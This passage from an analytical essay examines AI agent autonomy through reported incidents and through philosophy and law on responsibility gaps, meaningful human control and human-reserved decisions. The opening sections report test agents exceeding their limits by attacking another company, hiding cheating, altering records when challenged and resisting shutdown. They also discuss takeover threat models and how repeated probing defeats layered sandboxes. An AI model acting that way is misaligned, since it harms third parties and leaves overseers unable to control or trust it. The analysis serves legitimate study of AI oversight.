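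The same explanation does not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not given those agents open access to the internet, and attacking another company was not part of the task. OpenAI wanted to find out what its agents could do under the rules of the test, but their actions served a high score by any available means. Researchers call this gap a misaligned goal, so Bengio's first condition does seem to hold here, even if a sceptic can say that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI assigned them, which was to do well on the test.

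The panel makes the larger claim that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Its best evidence is that some of OpenAI's agents concealed their attempts to cheat, and AISI's agent altered its record when challenged. An agent that had merely misread the rules would have no reason to hide anything. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both cases arose in hacking tests, where covering one's tracks is part of doing the job well. A model could have learned to do that from descriptions of how human hackers work, without recognizing that it was deceiving its testers.

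It is even harder to establish that an agent acted "knowingly." Logs can show that an agent had an instruction in its input and then acted against it, and perhaps that it produced text acknowledging the conflict, but they can't show whether it knew anything in the way a person does. The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a system that pushes towards results its operators don't want, and gets past their attempts to limit it, is dangerous whether or not it has intentions. Moody is right that "rogue" is a poor word, but dropping it doesn't weaken the argument.

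Motives matter more for predicting what agents will do next. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself, he said in lectures introduced by the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the attack lacked two main elements: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

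Those are very large omissions, and much of the disagreement about future risk is over whether more capable agents would supply them. Christiano thinks that training produces models that seek high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A score-seeking agent has some reason to work around people, because they can end its run or disqualify its answer. Hiding a cheat from testers is a mild form of this. But an agent that only wants a score has no obvious reason to want control of a government, and may have nothing left to do once it has the score. The UN panel reports that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group, which hardly suggests a drive to survive, though a group with such members could be harder to shut down than a single agent.

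Christiano personally puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, without serious precautions. He hopes for better odds, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The July attack supports what he says about cheating much more than it supports his estimate.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

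AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their view in a four-page letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham, who asked AISI to publish the letter, read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors are "highly uncertain" but think that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's means of supervising and restraining it, and that serious harm could follow. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

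The two statements deserve different degrees of confidence. The first is a forecast, and the directors' uncertainty applies to it. The second describes current evidence and does not depend on future progress.

The forecast depends largely on AI doing AI research. In a detailed summary of the letter, Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs agents that produce the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days of output each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent a whole working day checking that output would have about ten minutes for each hour's worth of work.

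This is a problem well before AI reaches recursive self-improvement, the point at which it can run the whole process of building its successor. The directors warn that if AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Such reviews may soon be routine, and the reviewing model may share the agent's mistakes. Errors that slip through could then affect the next generation of models.

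The letter also covers the abilities that matter most for escaping a sandbox. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Security staff who plan on the older rate would soon be far behind, because task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year when it doubles every eight months and about 5.3-fold when it doubles every five.

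De Zoete and Burnikell don't know when development will speed up or by how much. They say shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Many of the figures are also the developers' own internal estimates, and Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in looking advanced. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments and independent researchers may learn late what those models can do. OpenAI's long silence about the wiki suggests that outsiders may also learn late about incidents.

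### What the incidents prove

Agents have clearly got past limits that people set for them, but it is much less clear that any agent has escaped human control in the full sense, meaning that people could not stop it. In the published accounts, OpenAI contained its agents after identifying them, and AISI caught its agent through an alert. These cases don't show that stopping an agent will always be easy. According to Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report in July found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, and that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would obey instructions.

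Opponents of full autonomy can reasonably conclude that if agents get out when people are trying to contain them, nobody should build agents without any containment. But the incidents also weaken the case for the semi-autonomous agents these opponents recommend, because all of the agents involved were semi-autonomous by design. Their operators had set limits that they intended to keep and could change. Mitchell and colleagues' case for such agents depends on the limits holding.

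A ban on building fully autonomous agents would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, because nobody involved was trying to build one. OpenAI could have complied with such a ban in good faith and still had 700 agents attack Hugging Face. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover how securely developers contain their agents and how quickly they notice a breach, including during tests that involve no customers.

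Limits on agents are useful even if agents sometimes get round them, though someone who favours full autonomy might disagree. Limits made the agents' behaviour easier to detect. AISI's alert first went off because its agent tried to get round a network restriction, and an agent with no restrictions cannot set off that kind of alert. Limits also give the operator something to tighten after a failure. OpenAI could respond to what happened in July with more isolated sandboxes because it already had sandboxes, whereas the owner of an agent that pays for its own servers might not know where to begin.

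These cases don't show how often agents escape. Nobody has published how many comparable runs ended without trouble, and most of the agents were taking hacking tests, which an agent that books travel will never be given. The wiki episode is a partial exception, since the agents there were using the site to cooperate on tasks and Techdirt does not connect it with a hacking test. The true number of incidents may also be higher than the known number, because the public learns only about those that someone notices and discloses.

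The UN panel found that other dangerous industries, including aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Layers work well when they fail independently, since three barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will then all fail together about once in a million attempts. This calculation no longer holds when an agent can keep trying until it finds the gap in each barrier, and 1,200 agents exchanging messages can search much faster. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, warned that the practices of other industries may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. A developer who relies on a sandbox would therefore have to test it again for each more capable model, and would need a way to detect a failure before the affected company does.

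## Does accountability limit how autonomous an agent may be?

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and for a week afterwards the company did not know that they had. Someone who expects such attacks to stay rare may still want a person to answer for each one. Some opponents of full autonomy build a separate argument on that demand, and it does not depend on how often agents cause harm:

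1. When a machine causes serious harm, some person must answer for it.
2. A person can answer for harm only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
3. A fully autonomous agent leaves nobody with that knowledge and control.
4. So nobody should use a fully autonomous agent where it could cause serious harm.

The idea that accountability limits machine autonomy is old in computing. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stating that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. The modern argument comes from two philosophical papers that agree about the problem but propose different responses.

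### Learning machines and killer robots

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary machines, where whoever controls the machine is responsible for what it does. A manufacturer tells the buyer what the machine will do, and the buyer accepts responsibility by using it that way. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

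Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. It then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can fairly say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars, which was never part of the program. Matthias also describes a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so these failures need not be anyone's mistake. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like these, where nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

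Today's agents mostly raise the same problem for a different reason. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while customers use it, so a developer can test the model that customers will get. But nobody wrote the rules it follows, and its behaviour depends on whatever text it reads while working. Matthias wrote that people can examine a neural network only by giving it inputs and observing the outputs, and that is still largely true.

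He thought it unrealistic to expect people to give such machines up. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist, where requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. He wanted morality and law to find a new way of dealing with the gap, so he supplies the second and third premises but rejects the conclusion.

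Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that accountability does limit autonomy in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers might have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and in any case could not predict what it would decide after learning from experience. The commander accepted a risk by ordering the mission, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the commander would be punished for a decision they did not control. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would regret if it turned out to be innocent.

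Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes responsibility. He thinks having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but the speed of combat will push armies to drop the requirement.

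Sparrow argues that someone must answer for a killing because taking a life without anyone accepting responsibility treats the enemy like vermin, and because grieving relatives should be able to learn who was responsible and why. Whether a machine should decide to kill at all, even if someone answers for it, is a separate question about dignity. Sparrow's reasons are specific to killing and don't carry over easily to a harm like a missed meeting. Matthias notes that when a rover is lost and nobody is at fault, society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. For commercial harm, the premise that someone must answer probably has to rest on incentives, since a company that can blame its software has less reason to be careful.

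### Control without a hand on the controls

People can give up moment-to-moment control of a system and still keep the kind of control that matters for responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to count as under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people had endorsed it without saying exactly what it meant.

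Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it does depends on how it would have behaved if those reasons or facts had been different. They describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a purchasing agent that stayed within budget only because every supplier happened to be cheap would not be tracking the budget.

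The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, each group meets only half of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap. They take the idea of tracing from cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but could have decided not to drink.

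Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, or even to watch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a highly autonomous system could stay under human control if people design it well, train its users and restrict where it operates. A car that cannot cope with cyclists might meet the conditions if it has its own lane. They thought the robotic weapons of 2018 would not meet them if the weapons could start attacks unsupervised in messy surroundings. So the third premise is false as a general claim, though it may well be true of particular systems. Meeting the conditions does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty.

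Tracing also reveals a weakness in the second premise. Matthias says in a footnote that knowing how 97% of lifts perform doesn't determine who is responsible, because a statistic cannot guarantee that a particular machine won't fail. But suppose a company knows that its agent places a disastrous order about once in every 10,000 orders and lets it place 50,000 a year. The managers cannot know which orders will go wrong, but they can expect about five disasters a year, and they chose to run that risk.

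The real gap in accountability then covers only kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, caused by a system that people designed and used with care. This gap should shrink as failures become public. Before July 2026, a developer might have claimed that it could not foresee agents in a test breaking into another company, but that claim would be hard to make now.

### Critics of the gap

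Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and denies that technology creates any gap. John Danaher sets out the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility can be traced to people, there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not suitable targets for blame, nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed.

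The second half of this dilemma does little to answer Sparrow, because it describes the situation he objects to, in which the victims have a serious complaint and nobody to take it to. He argues that people should not create that situation when they could avoid it. Tigard also suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility, but in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* he accepts that holding someone responsible works only if they can understand the demand and respond to it. A language model can produce a fluent apology, but there is little reason to think it would satisfy the victim.

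*Find the Gap* (2024), by Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, raises a better objection. People constantly act without full knowledge or control, and others hold them responsible anyway. If lacking full knowledge or control were enough to remove responsibility, humans would hardly ever be responsible either. Vallor and Vierkant think holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsible over time. On this view, society can hold a company to account for its agents partly because that will make the company more careful with its next agent.

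Peter Königs, another critic, asks why anyone should worry about a gap even if one exists. If Waymo's driverless taxis prevent most serious crashes, it would be strange to take them off the road because nobody is to blame for some of the remaining ones. Danaher even welcomes some gaps, in cases where every choice wrongs somebody and a machine could spare a person the guilt. That seems a poor reason to excuse a company's agent for an ordinary bad decision, but it does show that the first premise needs a defence.

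### Paying and answering

Law has long made people pay for harm they could not control. In England, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody proves negligence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that this sort of liability needs only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Courts or legislators would have to extend the rule on employers to cover software, because it applies to wrongs committed by employees, and software cannot commit a wrong in law.

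But someone who pays for a harm can still owe the victims an answer. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened, tell them what care he took and acknowledge his part in it, none of which an insurance payment does. Kiener calls this duty strict moral answerability and says that it arises when someone causes a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.

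Kiener applies this to a driverless lorry and finds too many responsible people rather than none. The engineers, the testers, the staff who checked compliance, the interface designers and the user may all have contributed, and each had some duty to prevent accidents. He admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine moral responsibility, and it's debatable whether a tester's work three years earlier "caused" a crash. But his account helps clarify the limits of the accountability argument.

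| What "answering" means | What it requires | Is it possible for a highly autonomous agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying compensation | A rule that assigns the loss, and enough money | Yes, up to what the party or its insurer can pay |
| Explaining and acknowledging | A part in causing the harm and a duty to guard against it | Yes, though perhaps without explaining the agent's particular choice |
| Taking blame or punishment | Knowledge and control, at the time or earlier | Only if someone was careless or worse |

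The second premise holds only for blame. And people already live with harms for which nobody deserves blame, including those caused by careful drivers.

### Who pays for a ruinous contract?

Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent buy timber through the company's account. An employee in the purchasing department types, "Lock in oak while it's cheap." The agent signs a three-year, £6 million contract for about ten times as much oak as the company needs, with no right to cancel. One firm trained the model, and another built the scaffold and sold the finished service to the furniture maker.

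If a furniture maker's AI agent orders timber, the supplier will ask the furniture maker for the money and will probably get it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Decisions about simpler programs support the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

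*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, comes closer to the timber contract. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. Most of the judges held that the trades were binding. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, they looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the program did only what he had written.

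That matters to the furniture maker, whose best hope of escaping the contract is to show that the supplier knew the order was a mistake. If a salesperson noticed the size of the order and kept quiet, the furniture maker has a case. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) offers states a similar rule for unexpected actions by automated systems. If the supplier was also using an agent, the Singapore approach is hard to apply, because no programmer wrote the rule by which a language model accepts an order. Matthias's problem therefore makes it harder to decide which company should bear the loss, although one of them still will.

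The furniture maker could then try to recover the loss from someone else. A claim against the employee would be weak, because they were acting for the company and did not sign anything. A claim against the scaffold builder would be stronger if the builder had promised a £50,000 spending limit and the limit failed, but not if the furniture maker had switched it off. Software contracts often cap damages, and if this one caps them at a year's fees of £40,000, the furniture maker recovers less than 1% of its loss. The model developer has no contract with the furniture maker, and English and American courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss without a special relationship.

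The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help a company with too much oak either. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for business use, or loss of personal files and similar data.

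If the agent instead ran the heating in a family's home and started a fire, the directive would help. The family could claim against the maker of the system and perhaps against the model developer as the maker of a defective component. They would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The court can also consider the product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it was defective. Unless a member state has removed the defence, the maker can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The family could then go uncompensated, so a small part of the responsibility gap remains.

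Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

The law therefore holds the furniture maker liable for the timber contract from the start. This seems fair, since the company's managers gave an agent the power to sign contracts without an effective limit. They can also explain that decision, even if nobody can explain why the agent ordered so much oak.

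### The nearest human

Now suppose that the scaffold prompted the employee to approve the contract, and they clicked "approve" among two hundred other requests. The company could report the loss as human error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protect the system and the people who built it.

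Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water, so they relied on a tank that stayed full, which misled them into thinking there was too much water, and they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error on its front page. The presidential commission found systemic problems, including the design of the control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

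Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. She opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. They also found that the software never correctly recognised the victim as a pedestrian crossing the road, and they criticised Uber's safety practices. The driver was at fault, but she was much easier to prosecute than a company is for its decisions about testing.

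Crumple zones, people who take the blame for systems they barely control, are a serious problem for the idea that putting a human in the process satisfies the accountability argument. The cheapest way to make someone responsible is to have a junior employee approve everything the agent does. The company can then give the regulator a name, but the agent has almost as much autonomy as before, and the person who answers for the agent has the least power to change it.

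### A ceiling or a duty to name someone

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. Sparrow could reply that it is still unfair to punish someone for a decision they did not control. Consent partly answers this objection. Someone who guarantees a friend's debt can fairly be made to pay it, but is not guilty of anything. The proposal therefore justifies making the person pay compensation and explain what happened better than it justifies blaming them. It works best if the person could have refused to deploy the robot, because they then controlled whether it was used.

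For most agents, the accountability argument therefore supports a duty to answer for the agent rather than a limit on its autonomy. Some party should accept that duty before the agent starts work. That party needs to understand what the agent can do, have the power to restrict or stop it, and be able to pay for the damage it could plausibly cause. A company worth £1 million could not meet the duty for an agent with unlimited power to sign contracts, but it could if the agent's commitments were limited to £50,000. The company could then let the agent work unsupervised within that limit.

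An agent that pays for its own servers is a harder case. Like a drunk driver, whoever knowingly launches one is responsible for what follows, so at first there is no gap in accountability. A gap opens if the owner dies, dissolves the company or was anonymous from the start, and the agent keeps earning and spending. Then there is nobody to pay for the harm, explain it or take the blame. Accountability is therefore a reason never to build an agent that can outlast everyone who answers for it.

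The argument is stronger in war, because Sparrow wants someone who can fairly be blamed for a death, and compensation is no substitute. But a commander who understands a weapon and confines it to a place where it can distinguish its targets might meet that demand. Accountability is least useful against the largest harms. After the kind of AI takeover that Christiano fears, no court would be left to hold a named executive liable or enforce an insurance policy, so a ban aimed at that danger has to be justified by the risk itself.

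## Are there decisions that should never be left to a machine?

Some critics object that certain decisions are not a machine's to make, even if the machine decides as well as a person or better, and even if a company accepts full responsibility for it and insures it against every loss. Philosophers and lawyers developed this objection mainly for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and some of them apply it to civilian life too.

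Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made the same distinction in a 2013 report for the United Nations. He conceded that armies might even have a duty to use robots that followed the laws of war better than soldiers do, but he called the moral question overriding. If it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it.

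Their case has three grounds, which are often lumped together under the word "dignity". First, anyone making a grave decision about a person owes that person consideration, which only a being that understands the stakes can give. Second, the decision-maker must be able to show mercy or refuse. Third, only people who answer to the public may exercise public authority.

### Consideration by someone who grasps the stakes

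The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians. Asaro thinks this obliges an attacker to consider the lives at risk, whereas an engineer might treat it only as a rule for sorting people into two groups. He points out that even the sorting takes judgement. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian loses protection only through an act that is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other, so someone has to work out, for example, whether a man with a rifle is fighting or defending his family.

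Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could weigh contradictory interpretations of a law. That is no longer a safe claim, since language models now set out rival readings of a statute on request, but his moral argument doesn't depend on it.

Heyns (2017) compares autonomous weapons with the mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria decides the fate of people it has never seen, and many lawyers think this violates the right to life even if all of those people are guilty. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon also decides in advance and in the abstract. The comparison is weaker for an agent that examines the details of each case, but Heyns would still object that a machine does not understand what a life is worth. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, bases the objection on machines' lack of consciousness,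 so it would no longer apply to a machine that became conscious.

A soldier killed by a bomb dies whether a person or a program released it. Heyns replies that how a person is killed matters as well as the result, but people often kill with very little thought. Patrick Lin notes in Defense One (2015) that few soldiers think about their enemy's moral worth when they pull the trigger, and that some act out of hatred. Heyns himself requires human deliberation only somewhere in the process, not for every shot, and accepts that commanders may target people by category.

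Anyone who thinks this is too thin to count as respect must either condemn most modern warfare or look for respect elsewhere. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* takes the second option, arguing that a weapon respects dignity if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Lin concedes one point to opponents of the weapons, that a human soldier could at least act for the right reasons.

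That possibility has value, but preserving it can mean more deaths. Suppose soldiers would hit the wrong person 500 times in 10,000 strikes and a machine would do so 100 times. Someone who insists on using soldiers has to justify 400 additional deaths by a kind of consideration that most of the victims would never have noticed.

Asaro sensibly proposes that the machine advise the soldier. If the weapon fires only when both agree, there can be no more than 100 wrongful strikes, because the soldier can only remove targets from the machine's list. Some lawful targets will escape, however, and may go on to kill someone. Accuracy is therefore a weak objection to human approval where holding back is safe, but a much stronger one where holding back also leads to deaths.

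### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when the law would let them shoot. Heyns acknowledges in his UN report that soldiers can be depraved, but says they can also show grace and compassion, while machines built to meet the minimum legal standard would never exceed it. He adds in a later article that a person facing a machine has nobody to plead with, and that even a faint hope of mercy is worth preserving.

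In 2022, the philosopher Erich Riesen published a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. He argues that they would spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing, which operators of remotely piloted drones still face. He also argues that they would make non-lethal warfare more practical, because a robot has no life to protect and could take risks to disarm or capture someone whom a frightened soldier would shoot.

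Riesen sees a benefit in nobody having to carry the burden of killing, while Heyns sees a loss. Heyns thinks people should feel the weight of each death because it makes their societies slower to fight. His example is the leaders who made the central decisions of a world war and then founded the United Nations. His claim is about psychology and politics, and one example is not much evidence for it.

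People's power to refuse orders is a stronger reason than mercy to keep some decisions in human hands, because it protects whole populations. Heyns repeats an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs police officers who will do it, and some may refuse. Developers can train AI models to refuse certain orders, but whoever controls the training chooses which orders, and a single update can change every copy. Human refusal is also a weaker safeguard when fewer people are involved. If one official approves the actions of ten thousand robots, only that official can refuse.

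### Public authority

Asaro argues that justice cannot be automated, because laws are always incomplete and somebody has to judge whether a rule fits a case. He sees due process as the right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. He therefore concludes that state officials who rule on someone's rights must be human, however well a machine performs.

Asaro's objection differs from the responsibility gap because it would remain even if a minister promised to answer for every verdict a machine gave. Heyns similarly thinks people would reject computer judges even if lawyers could not tell the computers' rulings from those of human judges. He offers this as a widely shared intuition, but a defendant facing a prejudiced judge may not share it. A firmer reason to leave such decisions to people is that citizens can question officials, remove them and take their place.

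States already let machines impose penalties, such as speeding fines from roadside cameras, and few people think this is wrong as long as drivers can appeal to a person. This suggests that a human should have the last word in disputed cases, but needs to make the initial decision only when an appeal would come too late to prevent the harm, as with prison.

### The trouble with "dignity"

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Pop asks what people mean when they say that these weapons violate dignity. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) describes the two meanings Pop considers. If dignity means the capacity to make one's own choices, any force that harms a person violates it. If it means a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult,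 but Pop finds that opponents of the weapons don't argue this.

Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, is the main critic. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher objects to applying dignity to the human species as a whole and to using it as a synonym for morality. He would limit it to a few basic rights of individuals, including rights against severe humiliation and against being treated merely as a means. He accepts that weapons can violate these rights by keeping civilians in constant dread, but a drone with a human pilot can do that too.

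Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but that other weapons do too, so campaigners should not rely on this argument alone. She finds it more convincing to argue that the machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put dignity first, because an argument based on poor targeting fails once targeting improves. They are right, and improvement since 2018 makes their point more pressing. But a lasting argument is not much use if "dignity" can mean almost anything, so it is better to drop the word and defend the three grounds separately.

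### Sentences, treatment, jobs and children

Asaro intended his principle to apply well beyond war, and lists arrest, deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare among the decisions it might cover. Heyns goes further and wants meaningful human control to guide the use of AI in general. That is too broad, because the three grounds apply to some civilian decisions much more than to others. In his UN report, Heyns himself does not object to machines that judge whether a tennis ball was out, because they only observe.

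| Decision | Must someone grasp the stakes? | Is mercy part of the job? | Is it an exercise of public authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of medical treatment | Yes, if it turns on the patient's circumstances | Sometimes, as an exception to a rule | Only in a public health service |
| Dismissal from a job | Usually | Often, as a second chance | Only for a public employer |
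| Removal of a child | Yes | Little, because the child's interests come first | Yes |

Sentencing is the clearest case. A judge could use a program to see how other courts sentenced similar offenders, which might reduce arbitrary differences, and still decide the sentence. Judges show mercy unevenly, and some of it probably goes to defendants who remind them of themselves. That justifies measuring what judges do, but not removing the only person in the process who can recognise that a rule has produced a cruel result.

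Medical decisions should not all be treated alike. Matthias's program for diagnosing lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist answers a factual question, and a patient is plainly better off with an accurate machine than with no diagnosis. Refusing to pay for an operation involves weighing one patient's need against a rule or a budget, and the rule of joint agreement works well here. A machine could approve treatment by itself and pass every proposed refusal to a doctor, whose review could reduce the number of wrongful refusals but never increase it. This would require some extra spending and delay decisions for the patients whose cases go to the doctor.

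The argument is weaker for dismissing workers. A private employer has no public authority, the worker can usually find another job, and plenty of human managers sack people carelessly. Still, losing a job can mean losing a home, and a worker whose output fell while her husband was dying needs someone who can understand why that matters. The same reasoning hardly applies to scheduling shifts.

Removing a child from its parents is the hardest of the four decisions, because wrongly removing a child and leaving one in danger are both terrible mistakes. If a person can only veto removals that a machine proposes, a child the machine missed stays in danger, so people must also be able to decide on a removal the machine didn't propose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical tool scores calls to the child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20, and staff decide which families to investigate. The tool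 does not decide whether to remove a child, but a low score could still lead a busy office to overlook one in danger. The people who take the calls therefore need to act on what they hear as well as on the score.

### What the law already reserves

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. In practice, Article 22 often guarantees access to a human only after a machine has decided. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept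 the strictest limits for sensitive data such as health records.

Other laws reserve particular decisions for humans. Since January 2025, Californian health insurers have had to leave denials of care on grounds of medical necessity to a doctor or another qualified health professional. In September 2026 California also enacted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in 2025. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider a computer's risk score but may not let it determine the sentence. The EU's AI Act states in its preamble that humans must make the final decision in court. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

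None of these rules limits how autonomous an agent may be in general. An agent can work unsupervised on a company's accounts for a week without making any such decision, and a simple program that isn't an agent can deny someone an operation. The argument therefore supports a list of decisions reserved for people, which legislators can extend or shorten as they learn more. It bears on fully autonomous agents only indirectly. If nobody can control an agent, nobody can guarantee that it will leave the reserved decisions alone. A developer can ensure this only by not giving the agent the means to make them, for example by not letting a personnel agent end a contract or cancel a worker's pass.

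### When the human only signs

Laws that restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, or by a machine "alone", make it easy for employers and insurers to comply by adding a signature and changing nothing else. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, doctors legally made every one of those decisions, but patients did not get the consideration that the first ground requires.

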